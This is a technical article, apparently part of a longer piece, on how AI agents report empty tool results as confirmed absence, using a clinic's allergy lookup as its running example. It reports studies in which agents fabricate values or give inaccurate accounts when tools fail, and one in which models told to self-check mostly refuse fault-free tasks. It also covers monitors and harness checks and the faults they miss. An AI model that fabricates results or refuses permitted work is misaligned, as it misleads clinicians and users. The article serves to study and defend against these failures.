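The designers of FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records, had to deal with the same ambiguity. HL7's *Resource AllergyIntolerance*, from the organisation that publishes FHIR, distinguishes three cases: a statement that the patient has no known allergies, a record that simply leaves allergies out, and a statement that nobody has reviewed them. If a list is empty, the sender can attach one of six reasons, which HL7's *List Empty Reasons* (2023) defines:

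| Reason | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Nil known | After reasonable investigation, a clinician judges that there is nothing to list |
| Not asked | Nobody has investigated |
| Information withheld | The sender left out the contents for privacy or confidentiality |
| Unavailable | Nobody can obtain the information, for example because the patient is unconscious |
| Not started | Work on the list has not begun |
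| Closed | The list is no longer relevant or useful |

The definition of "nil known" rules out what the clinic's wrapper did. It requires a positive statement by a clinical user, and a computer may not assert it by default just because it has no other information.

HL7 generally prefers an explicit entry to an empty list with a reason. After asking the patient, staff would store an entry with the code "No known allergy", and a search for allergy entries would return it. In the four-outcome format, that search ends in `found`, and the assistant can tell the nurse that somebody recorded "no known allergy" and when. A `none_found` result still supports only the claim "no allergies on file". If staff later discover a penicillin allergy, though, they must mark the old entry as refuted.

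FHIR's reasons for an empty list mainly describe what people did, not whether a query ran, and none clearly covers a timeout. A tool that reads FHIR records therefore needs to report the outcome of its search as well as FHIR's reason. A wrapper that converts the FHIR list into a plain Python list discards the reason, so "nil known" and "not asked" both become `[]`.

### Missing names and failed servers

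The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into network addresses. *Negative Caching of DNS Resolution Failures* (Wessels, Carroll and Thomas, 2023) sorts DNS lookup results into three types. The resolver, the program that looks up the name, may receive the data, confirmation that the data doesn't exist, or no useful information about whether it exists.

*Negative Caching of DNS Queries (DNS NCACHE)* (Andrews, 1998) further divides the second type into NXDOMAIN, where the name doesn't exist, and NODATA, where the name exists but has no record of the requested type. For example, a name may have a web address but no mail server.

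NODATA has no code of its own. The server returns the "no error" code with an empty answer. A referral to another server can have the same code and an empty answer, but it doesn't indicate whether the data exists. A resolver has to use other parts of the reply to tell the two apart, and Andrews reports that many resolvers of the time got this wrong. This is a good argument for an explicit `outcome` field, because without one an agent would have to infer the outcome from an empty list.

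The type of result also affects how long a cache should keep it. Andrews suggests keeping negative answers for one to three hours by default, but forbids keeping a server failure for more than five minutes. A clinic that caches replies could likewise keep `not_checked` for a much shorter time than `none_found`, so that a ten-minute outage doesn't affect answers for the rest of the day.

DNS servers also gave false "does not exist" answers before these rules. In several early versions of BIND, a DNS server program, a backup server that restarted and couldn't reach the main one would answer authoritatively that the names it was responsible for did not exist. According to a history that Andrews includes, this bug was partly why negative answers caused trouble in the cache of CHIVES, an early resolver. Its developer then limited how long the cache kept them.

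### The error flag in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol's error flag, `isError`, doesn't reliably separate "none found" from "not checked". In an example from the protocol's TypeScript documentation, a tool searches for a note that doesn't exist and returns `isError: true`, with a message listing the notes that do exist. The page recommends the same flag for a missing record, a bad argument and a temporary fault in an outside service.

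This makes sense for notes, because a wrong ID is probably the model's mistake and the message helps the model correct it. But for most patients with an empty allergy list, the model hasn't made a mistake, so an error flag would only encourage pointless retries.

Leaving the flag out doesn't help either. Model Context Protocol's *CallToolResult*, a page on the PHP version, states that an unset flag counts as false, meaning that the call succeeded. A newer field, `resultType`, doesn't show how much a search covered either. Its value `complete` distinguishes a finished call from one that needs more input, such as a username, and in the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol specification, error replies have this value too.

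The clinic can still fit its four outcomes into the protocol by having the tool declare an output format that requires `outcome` to be one of the four. The specification then requires the server to follow that format and recommends that the client check it. Only `not_checked` should set `isError` to true, which matches how the specification treats failures in outside services.

The TypeScript kit skips the format check when `isError` is true, so the clinic would need its own test to catch a `not_checked` reply that lacks a cause. The tool should also put the outcome in the reply's text, not only in its structured data, because the model receives only the text of an error.

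A `partly_checked` reply should include a way to continue the search. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions (*Key Changes*, 2026), so a server can't rely on the connection to track where a search stopped. Instead, the tool can return a marker for the next page, which the model can send back in its next call.

### What frameworks do with exceptions

The rewritten wrapper handles timeouts and lets every other exception escape. What the model then receives depends on the framework.

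The TypeScript kit passes on the message of any uncaught exception, but the Model Context Protocol documentation for C# guarantees this only for `McpException`. A C# developer who wants the model to read "timed out" can therefore throw that exception or build the error reply by hand.

By default, LangChain's *ToolNode*, a component that runs tool calls, catches errors caused by invalid arguments and returns a description to the model, but re-raises errors from inside the tool. If the developer's own code doesn't catch such an error, the run stops. The nurse then gets no answer, which is safer than a false one. But a developer may add a catch-all handler to the tool to prevent crashes, and then the model again receives `[]`.

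MCP now also sends argument errors to the model. Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors* explains that the model can learn from the message and retry with corrected values. An assistant that sent the date `14/03/2026` to a service expecting another format could then fix it.

The default may also work for some tools and not others. GitLab's *Tool error propagation differs on a per tool basis* describes an agent harness that turns exceptions that escape a tool into set phrases, such as "tool exception occurred due to". It then searches the replies for those phrases to decide which calls failed. But many tools, including the one that creates merge requests, catch exceptions in their own code, so the harness doesn't add the phrases to those failures. The search could also flag a successful reply as a failure, for instance if the agent read a log file containing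 one of the phrases. A separate outcome field would avoid both problems.

Developers can test a framework's default by writing a tool that always raises an exception and reading exactly what the model receives.

### Positive controls

The wrapper can report only the failures it detects. If the records service itself turns a timeout into an empty list with a total of zero, the wrapper will label the result `none_found`. That label is arguably worse than a bare `[]` because it makes the result look verified.

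A *positive control* can expose this kind of failure. It is a query for something known to exist, run to show that the search works. If the control finds nothing, the wrapper should report `not_checked`.

*"Not found" is not "does not exist"* comes with a small program that demonstrates the method in nine cases, using the four invented chat messages described earlier. Six of the cases correspond to the four outcomes:

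| Search | Result | Equivalent outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "alpha" in all messages | Three messages | `found` |
| "alpha" in channel CH01 on 2 January | One message | `found` |
| "alpha" in channel CH01 on 3 January | Nothing, and the control succeeds | `none_found` |
| "alpha" with a limit of one result | One message, with the result marked incomplete | `partly_checked` |
| An invalid channel | Error | `not_checked` |
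| An unreadable file | Error | `not_checked` |

The other three cases are the control itself, a deliberately broken filter and a different set of messages. The control searches for "beta" with the same channel and date filters as the empty search, and must find the one message that matches. A second program accepts the empty result only when it comes with that control. It also compares a fingerprint of the file, so a control run on one set of messages can't support a search of another.

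The blog's author tested the programs by planting eight faults in copies of them. The tests had to catch both missing results and a checker that wrongly rejected the correct empty result. The demonstration shows that a program can verify an absence without treating every empty result as suspect. It involves no language model or live service, so it doesn't show how agents would use such a check.

A control can miss a failure that affects only some records. Suppose the clinic's records are spread evenly over ten servers, and the one that holds patient 4471's record is down. A control that looks up a randomly chosen patient's known allergy would still pass nine times in ten, because it would reach a working server. Controls on three different servers would detect the outage only 30% of the time. A control on every server would detect it, but could still miss a single damaged record.

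The clinic could also request a field that patient 4471's own record must contain, such as date of birth. Getting it back would show that the record is reachable, but wouldn't test the allergy search. The clinic would need both controls, and even then an allergy entry could be missing from an otherwise intact record.

Imperfect controls are still useful. In the earlier case, 10% of searches for existing entries fail unseen. Suppose outages of the whole service cause eight of those ten percentage points and faults in single records cause the other two. A successful control rules out the outages, so the chance that an allergy is on file after an empty result falls from 5.9% to 2.9%. For a search known to have finished, the chance is 2.1%.

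### What to do with an unknown

If the result is `not_checked`, the assistant can retry, use another source or ask a person. The cause determines which of these makes sense:

| Cause | Can a retry help? | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Yes | Wait briefly and try again |
| Rate limit | Yes, after the limit resets | Wait, or use another source |
| Expired login | No | Ask staff to log in again |
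| Permission refused | No | Ask someone who has access |
| Invalid filter value | Only with a different value | Correct the value and search again |

The AWS guidance *Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* recommends a fixed order of fallbacks for critical tools: a second tool, then a reduced service, and finally a person. AWS advises keeping this order in a shared tool registry so that developers don't have to update every agent separately.

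The clinic's assistant might try the records service first, then the pharmacy, then last night's copy of the records, and then ask the patient. Each fallback has a different scope, so the assistant should name the source it used.

When the assistant asks a person for help, it should say what failed and what it needs. A nurse will find "An error occurred" less useful than "I could not reach the allergy records. Please ask the patient about drug allergies before prescribing."

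### Failing open and failing closed

Sometimes no source is available in time, and the clinic must decide whether to go on without an answer. When a check can't run, it *fails open* if the action goes ahead and *fails closed* if the action stops.

A website's certificate vouches for the site's identity, and its issuer can revoke it, for example after someone steals the site's secret key. A browser can ask the issuer's server whether the certificate is still valid, but if the server doesn't respond, browsers have traditionally loaded the page anyway, which is called failing open. If they didn't, an outage at one issuer could block a large number of websites. But failing open also lets an attacker who controls the user's network impersonate the site with a revoked certificate by blocking the check.

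DNS uses both policies. Wessels and colleagues note that a resolver may return possibly outdated data when it can't refresh an expired copy, which is a way of failing open. But resolvers that verify digital signatures on DNS data treat a lookup as failed if they can't establish the chain of trust.

The clinic's original wrapper failed open without anyone having chosen that policy. With `not_checked`, the clinic can set a policy for each action. A simple rule is to go on if

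P(exists) × cost of a miss < cost of delay

Here, P(exists) is the chance that the record exists, given the search so far. Suppose the clinic sets the cost of prescribing without knowing about a recorded allergy at 1,000 units, and the cost of delaying a prescription at 50. It should then go on only if the chance of an allergy on file is below 5%:

| State of the search | Chance of an allergy on file | Expected cost of going on | Decision |
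|---|---|---|---|
| Finished, nothing found | 2.1% | 21 | Go on |
| Empty, 10% unseen failures, control passed | 2.9% | 29 | Go on |
| Empty, 10% unseen failures, no control | 5.9% | 59 | Wait |
| Not run | 30% | 300 | Wait |

The rule can also be used to estimate the value of the error messages. In the earlier group of 1,000 patients, the wrapper returned `[]` for 758, each with a 7.6% chance of an allergy on file. That is above 5%, so the clinic should delay all 758 prescriptions, for a loss of 37,900 units. If the wrapper reported the four outcomes separately, the clinic would delay only the 150 prescriptions whose searches failed, losing 7,500 units. It would go ahead with the other 608 and miss about 13 allergies, losing about 13,000 units. Separating the outcomes therefore cuts the total loss by nearly half, to a little over 20,000 units.

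These sums assume that a delay will reveal the allergy. If it might not, the left side of the rule should be multiplied by the chance that it will. Suppose the patient is unconscious and the records service is unlikely to recover soon, so waiting has only a 10% chance of revealing the entry. The expected benefit of waiting is 0.3 × 0.1 × 1,000, or 30 units, which is less than the harm from delay. The doctor should proceed without waiting, but because the assistant reported that it couldn't check, the doctor can choose a drug that is less likely to cause a reaction.

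The clinic's staff should decide in advance how much harm a mistake or a delay would do, because this depends on the action. If the assistant can't find a patient's photograph, being wrong about its absence does almost no harm, and the work should go on. For deletions, a mistake usually does serious harm and waiting does little. *"Not found" is not "does not exist"* describes an inventory note that marked two drafts, totaling 16,129 words, for deletion as copies of published articles. A later check found neither among 454 published posts. The note included a warning that nobody had independently verified an earlier conclusion, but it didn't require anyone to check before deleting the files.

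### False alarms, retry loops and longer replies

Staff may stop reading the warnings if they see too many. In the group of 1,000 patients, 150 searches fail, and 105 of those patients have no allergy on file, so seven in ten warnings would lead the nurse to ask about an allergy that isn't in the records. Each warning is still accurate, since the assistant couldn't check, but the clinic should try to reduce them. If the wrapper retries first and half of the retries succeed, 75 warnings remain. The assistant can also leave out the warning when an allergy wouldn't affect the visit, such as when a patient is only collecting a letter.

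`partly_checked` is easier to overuse. If a service never supplies a total, a cautious programmer might attach this outcome to every reply, and it would soon mean nothing to the nurse. The wrapper should request more pages until the service indicates there are none left. It can also state a narrower scope it can fully cover, such as notes from the past year.

Explicit failures also prompt retries, which can overload a service that is already struggling. Wessels and colleagues cite an experiment on large public DNS resolvers in which queries for one domain rose from a normal average of about 50 per second to 60,000 per second when the domain's servers returned failures. Their standard therefore allows a resolver at most three queries to the same server by the same route before it must treat the server as unresponsive. The resolver must then remember the failure for at least one second, and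 should wait longer after each further failure, up to five minutes.

An agent needs one overall limit on attempts, because retries at different levels multiply. If the wrapper, the harness and the model each make up to three attempts, one question can produce 27 calls. The harness should enforce the limit, since a model may lose count or ignore an instruction. AWS also recommends an automatic cutoff. In its example, the software blocks a tool after five timeouts in a row, or when half of the calls in a minute fail, and tests it again after 30 seconds. During the block, the clinic's tool can return `not_checked` at once, so the nurse doesn't wait ten seconds for each failure.

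The new replies are also longer. Tuesday's reply takes about 220 characters instead of two, so replies from 20 sources would add about 4,400 characters, a page or two of text. That is a small addition for a current model, and the wrapper can shorten it by omitting null fields. The order of the fields matters more, because some harnesses keep only the beginning of a long result. The wrapper should put the outcome, scope and counts before the entries, so that if the result is cut off, the model still sees the total and can tell that the list is incomplete.

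## Stopping an unsupported claim before it reaches the user

The clinic's rewritten wrapper passes on every failure it detects, but it can't report a failure that the records service hides. The clinic may also depend on tools whose code it can't change. It therefore needs a way to stop a false "no known drug allergies" between the tool's reply and the nurse. Researchers have tested several safeguards for this stage, which differ mainly in the evidence they use:

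| Safeguard | Evidence | Response to a suspect result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The tool's reply, as the model reads it | The model decides |
| Monitor | The reply or draft answer, compared with other text from the run or with earlier replies | Sends the model a warning or correction |
| Enforcement by the harness | Extra queries to the same service | Withholds the value |

### A required status line

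Sethi and colleagues tried to reduce the 14.10% rate of dishonest answers in their benchmark by changing only the prompt. None of the framework prompts they had read covered tool failure, so they added an instruction for it. The model must write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before answering. It must choose FAILED if the tool returned no usable value, for example an error, a null, an empty result or a redacted placeholder.

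They compared this with two instructions that told the model to verify the reply but gave it no failure label to choose:

| Change to the deployment prompt | Dishonest answers | Items improved | Items worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.10% | – | – |
| Status line added | 0.87% | 92 | 1 |
| "Verify" replaces "rely on the tool" | 4.51% | 73 | 7 |
| "Verify" added | 6.54% | 67 | 15 |

The researchers attribute the difference to the label. A prompt that requires an answer, even a verified one, gives the model no approved way to report that it doesn't have one. This explanation is plausible, but the winning instruction also lists six of the benchmark's eight failure types. The researchers chose it using half of the benchmark's fields and confirmed it on the other half, but both halves contained the same failure types, so some of the gain could come from the listed examples rather than the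 label.

The line also reduced dishonest answers with the prompts of three agent frameworks. The rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09% with CrewAI's prompt (measured on the confirmation half), from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex's and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents'. These reduced rates are still at least four times the 0.87% above, so a team should test the line with its own prompt.

A harness can find the line with a simple text search. The judge rated the answer honest in at least 99.69% of cases when the model wrote FAILED, but the model fabricated in 45.8% to 49.1% of cases when it left the line out. A harness could therefore treat a missing line as a warning sign and ask the model to answer again.

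The study couldn't measure how often the line makes a model reject good results, because every reply in the benchmark was unusable. The wording is a particular problem for questions about absence, because it lists an empty result as a failure. On Monday, when the search finished and found no allergies, a model that followed the line exactly would have written FAILED. In the earlier group of 1,000 patients, it would write FAILED for the 608 whose searches finished empty as well as the 150 whose searches failed.

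The clinic could add a third value, `NONE_FOUND`, but a model that receives only `[]` can't tell whether to use that or `FAILED`. The wrapper has to supply the outcome, and then the harness can write the line itself.

### An instruction not to invent values

Kaynar and colleagues tested a plainer instruction, which told agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value that no tool had returned. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% of runs, while correct answers barely changed, from 45.6% to 44.9%. The effect depended on the fault:

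| Fault | Fabricated, without the instruction | Fabricated, with it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission denied | 15% | 6% |
| Login required | 13% | 7% |
| Network error | 14% | 10% |
| Partial data | 38% | 40% |

The instruction against inventing values helped when the agent received an error message, because the message showed that the data was missing. It doesn't change what an agent does when it adds up half the rows of a table, because the agent has no sign that it is inventing anything.

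### Checking the answer against the tool's output

Kaynar and colleagues also added a monitor based on a second, stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Once a tool has returned an error, this model reviews each of the agent's steps and can send up to five corrections per run, such as an instruction to stop repeating a call that will never succeed.

Before the answer goes out, the monitor applies up to four checks:

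1. Code looks for the answer's main values in the tools' output, and the monitor objects if none of them appears there.
2. If the answer contains no value that code can check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
3. If the answer is a sum, an average or a count, code recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved. This happens before any objection under check 1, because a correct total may not appear in any tool's output.
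4. In the remaining cases, the second model checks whether the answer addresses the question that the user asked.

The agent can revise its answer once after an objection. An early version of the check asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 to correct ones, so the researchers moved most of the checking into code.

| Set-up | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabricated, partial data only |
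|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% | 38.3% |
| Monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 33.0% | 32.1% |
| Monitor without check 4 | 54.7% | 13.4% | 31.9% | 40.7% |

The monitor is a clear improvement overall, but it has drawbacks. Reviewing the agent's steps took an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run, and the agent averaged 11 steps per run. With the monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 points, but its rate of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points.

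The $32,000 total from half a table illustrates why the monitor did so little for partial data. The tool returned no error, so nothing would have prompted the second model to review the agent's steps. (The monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 monitored runs with this fault.) At the end, code would add up the rows the agent received, get 32,000 and accept the answer, because it has no record of the missing rows. It would also accept "No allergies", because that agrees with an empty list.

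### Warnings attached to suspicious results

A monitor can also compare a reply with earlier replies from the same tool. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, describe a program that learns rules from runs without faults, for example that a price is always positive or that the flight number in the reply matches the one in the request. If a new reply breaks a rule, the program passes it on unchanged with a warning and a list of tools the agent could try next, but the agent can ignore both.

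The researchers tested this on 80 difficult workflows from ToolMaze, all with silent faults. Four models completed 10.9% of them without the program and 28.1% with it. The list of tools seems to have mattered more than the warning. In a separate experiment that attached a warning to every result, agents completed 43 of 114 runs when the warning included the list and 30 when it didn't, compared with 29 with no warning. A team that writes such warnings should tell the agent where else to look. A general caution did about as well as one that named the broken rule, although the experiment could have missed a difference of less than about 18 points.

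The program detects only faults that break one of its rules. Panthi and Abdelfattah also injected faults modelled on the incidents Wu documented in the personal-assistant system, and the program detected fewer than half. It caught all 18 cases of one kind of swallowed error, but only 6 of the 20 error pages returned as data and none of the 16 truncated replies. It probably wouldn't help with the clinic's empty list either. Many patients have no allergies, so any rule learned from working lookups would have to allow an empty list.

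False warnings were fairly rare, occurring in 14 of 114 runs of workflows without faults. The completion rate was the same with and without the program, though five runs succeeded only with it and five only without it.

These results measure completed tasks, not false claims. When Dip and colleagues applied Outcome Monitors to counting questions, 72.2% of answers were wrong, compared with 74.0% with no safeguard. A wrong count is usually a positive whole number in the right field, so it rarely breaks a learned rule.

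### Testing a count with extra queries

SilentGuard, the harness built by Dip and colleagues, gets its evidence by sending more queries to the same service. Its main test uses the fact that every record either meets a condition or doesn't. Let *C* be one condition in a request, let *G* be all the others, and let N be the count that the service returns. Then:

N(*G* and *C*) + N(*G* and not *C*) = N(*G*)

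In the earlier example, the clinic had 6,200 patients, 310 of them with a penicillin allergy, and the service ignored the misnamed allergy filter. There is only one condition here, so *G* is simply all patients:

| Query | Working service | Service that ignores the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a penicillin allergy | 310 | 6,200 |
| Patients without one | 5,890 | 6,200 |
| Sum of the two | 6,200 | 12,400 |
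| All patients | 6,200 | 6,200 |

The sum of 12,400 can't be right, so the harness can detect that the service didn't answer the request as sent, even without the correct count.

SilentGuard runs this test for each condition, which takes six extra queries for a request with three conditions. If a count fails, the harness repeats the request once. If the count fails again, the harness removes it from the reply before the model reads it. The harness then accepts only answers whose count has passed the test. After rejecting two other counts, it answers on the model's behalf that the count can't be determined.

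The harness also blocks requests that use a parameter missing from the service's published list. When it can check only against learned rules, it attaches a warning and leaves the value in place, because those rules can be wrong.

The test assumes no missing values, as Dip and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the allergy field is null for 1,000 patients whom nobody has asked, and the service leaves them out of both groups. The sum is then 310 + 4,890 = 5,200, which doesn't match 6,200, so the harness would withhold the count of 310 even though it is the correct number of allergies on file. A clinic with such records would need to count the nulls as a third group.

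### Warnings, permission and enforcement

Dip and colleagues compared several ways of acting on this test, using a catalogue of invented records and six faults that return a wrong count with a success code. The figures are averages over seven open models:

| Safeguard | Wrong answers with a fault | Lowest and highest model | Correct answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 32–87% | 84.9% |
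| Warning that the count failed the test | 70.1% | 19–87% | 86.3% |
| Warning, plus permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% | 83.5% |
| Harness withholds the count | 1.7% | 0–4% | 84.9% |

The models often took the warning into account but still reported the number. Their average stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and they mentioned the warning in 40% of their wrong answers. Allowing models to abstain helped a great deal on average, but the effect varied so much between them that a team would need to test its own model before relying on it.

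Neither allowing the model to answer "cannot be determined" nor withholding suspect counts worked without results from the extra queries. A prompt that allowed that answer but didn't include those results left 73.3% of answers wrong. In another comparison, a judge model rated each count and the harness withheld those rated suspect. This left 70.8% of answers wrong when the judge read only the reply, and 6.1% when it also had the results of the extra queries.

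This may also explain why the status line worked so well for Sethi and colleagues. A reply such as `[REDACTED]` shows that something failed, so the model needed only an approved way to report it. An incorrect count or the clinic's `[]` gives no sign of failure.

Three newer models from OpenAI had the same problem. The table gives their wrong answers when there was a fault:

| Model | No safeguard | Warning | Warning and permission | Withheld |
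|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

A warning was nearly enough for Sol but not for the other two. The researchers also told these models to run the test themselves. Wrong answers fell to 4.5% on average, but correct answers on tasks without a fault dropped from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models mostly refused to answer. It is therefore better to have the harness run the test. These runs took place on an internal platform at the biotechnology company Genentech, whose policy doesn't allow the logs to be released, so outsiders can't check the counts.

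### What withholding costs

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by withholding the count. In runs with a fault, 95.8% of its responses were that the count couldn't be determined, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Some of the counts it withheld were right. For example, one fault made the service ignore the word "not", which broke the test's own queries but often left the original count correct.

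The tradeoff between answering fewer questions and giving fewer wrong answers depends on how often the service fails. Dip and colleagues estimate that if a quarter of calls had a fault, SilentGuard would answer 67% of questions and get 3.3% of those wrong, while an agent without a safeguard would answer 90% and get 24.6% of those wrong.

The 1.7% figure also applies only to faults that the test was designed to detect. After fixing the method, the researchers wrote six new faults and ran the harness on 216 tasks without a model:

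| Harness | Wrong | Correct | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 132 | 84 | 0 |
| SilentGuard | 53 | 41 | 122 |
| Automatic repair | 102 | 79 | 35 |

SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 61.1% to 24.5%, but it also cut correct answers from 38.9% to 19.0%. All 53 remaining wrong answers came from cases where the wrong counts still added up. In most of these cases, the service was matching related forms of a word as well as the exact word.

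Automatic repair recalculates a failed count by another route and releases the result if it passes a test of its own. On the original faults, it answered correctly 57.3% of the time and wrongly 3.0% of the time. Many users would prefer this to no answer. On the new faults, it released 49 wrong counts marked as verified. These are more dangerous than ordinary wrong counts because the label removes the user's main reason to check.

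Blocking a bad request before it runs has a much smaller downside. When Dip and colleagues gave agents a slightly wrong filter name, SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 69.5%. Almost all of this improvement came from rejecting unknown parameter names, since that check alone did equally well. After a rejection, the agent could correct the name and try again, whereas an agent whose count keeps failing the test often has no better query to send.

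### When every count is zero

The count test has a blind spot that matters a great deal for false absences. Suppose the records service loses its connection to the database and returns 0 for every query. There are then 0 patients with a penicillin allergy, 0 without one and 0 in total:

0 + 0 = 0

The counts add up, so the harness accepts the answer, and the assistant can tell the nurse that no patient in the clinic is allergic to penicillin. If a service returns the same number *c* to every query, it passes the test only when *c* is 0, because the test requires *c* + *c* = *c*.

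Dip and colleagues didn't include such an outage among the faults they studied, but they warn that a service can pass the test if its errors are consistent with one another.

The test can also miss partial gaps. Suppose permissions hide 40 of the 310 patients with a penicillin allergy and 760 of the others. The service returns 270 and 5,130, which add up to its total of 5,400, so the test passes. This can confirm that the service applied the filter consistently, but not that it searched every record. The test would miss a stale copy or a missing archive for the same reason. A gap that changes from one query to the next can stop the counts from adding up, which probably explains why the test detected a partly unavailable database in all 36 of the researchers' tasks.

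SilentGuard's checks on lists have a similar limit. They can confirm that every returned record meets the conditions but can't detect a record the service never returned. The researchers graded an empty list as "no answer" instead of as a wrong answer, so their error rates for lists don't measure false absence.

The clinic can close the largest gap with a positive control, which checks that the total number of patients is above zero. The harness already retrieves this total for requests with one condition. It could allow "none" only when the wrapper's outcome is `none_found` and the control has passed, and otherwise replace it with "could not check". This is easiest when the assistant fills in a form, because code can block the value "none" in a field more reliably than it can recognise every sentence that means the same thing.

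### A test with paired lookups

A team can measure false absences in its own system by asking each question twice, once with the search working and once with it broken. For the clinic, the test could run as follows:

1. Set up 100 invented patients in a test copy of the records, 50 with a drug allergy and 50 without.
2. Ask the assistant whether each patient has any drug allergies on file, in a new conversation each time. Do this once with the service working and once with a fault.
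3. Inject the fault between the records service and the wrapper, so that the test covers the wrapper, the harness and the prompt together. Leave the records themselves unchanged.
4. Repeat the broken half with different faults, such as a timeout, an expired login, an error inside a reply with status 200, and an empty reply to every query.
5. Save the exact text that the model received, and check that each fault took effect.

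The last step is easy to neglect. Panthi and Abdelfattah discarded a run after finding that only 58% of their injected faults had hit the intended tool. In 118 of the 2,100 runs by Kaynar and colleagues, the agent never made the call that was supposed to fail.

Two rates then describe the result:

- false absence: the share of failed searches that the assistant answers with "none";
- needless abstention: the share of finished, empty searches that it answers with anything other than "none".

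The team should also check that the assistant reports the allergies it finds when the search works. The following figures are invented, but they show how to interpret the two rates:

| Set-up | False absence | Needless abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Original wrapper | 90% | 10% |
| Original wrapper with a status line | 12% | 88% |
| Wrapper with four outcomes | 1% | 4% |

The original wrapper gives the model `[]` whether the search finished or failed, so the two rates add up to about 100% whatever the prompt. If a team gets a sum close to 100%, it should repair the tool rather than the prompt. If the sum is well below 100% but the model still makes false claims of absence, it is probably receiving some sign of the failure and not acting on it. In that case, a better prompt or enforcement by the harness could help.

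The team should calculate the rates separately for each fault. An assistant that handles timeouts perfectly but always reports an expired login as "none" could still have a good average.

The two rates also need weighting by how often searches fail in practice. Suppose 10,000 lookups return `[]` and 200 of them (2%) are failures. With the invented figures above, adding the status line would prevent 156 false absences but cause 7,644 more needless abstentions. A clinic might accept that trade-off for allergies if asking the patient takes only a few seconds, but probably not for photographs.

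If the assistant makes no false claims of absence in a test of 50 failed searches, the true rate could still be almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it makes none in 300, the upper limit falls to about 1%. The extra searches should use different patients and wordings, because a model often gives the same answer when it gets the same text again.
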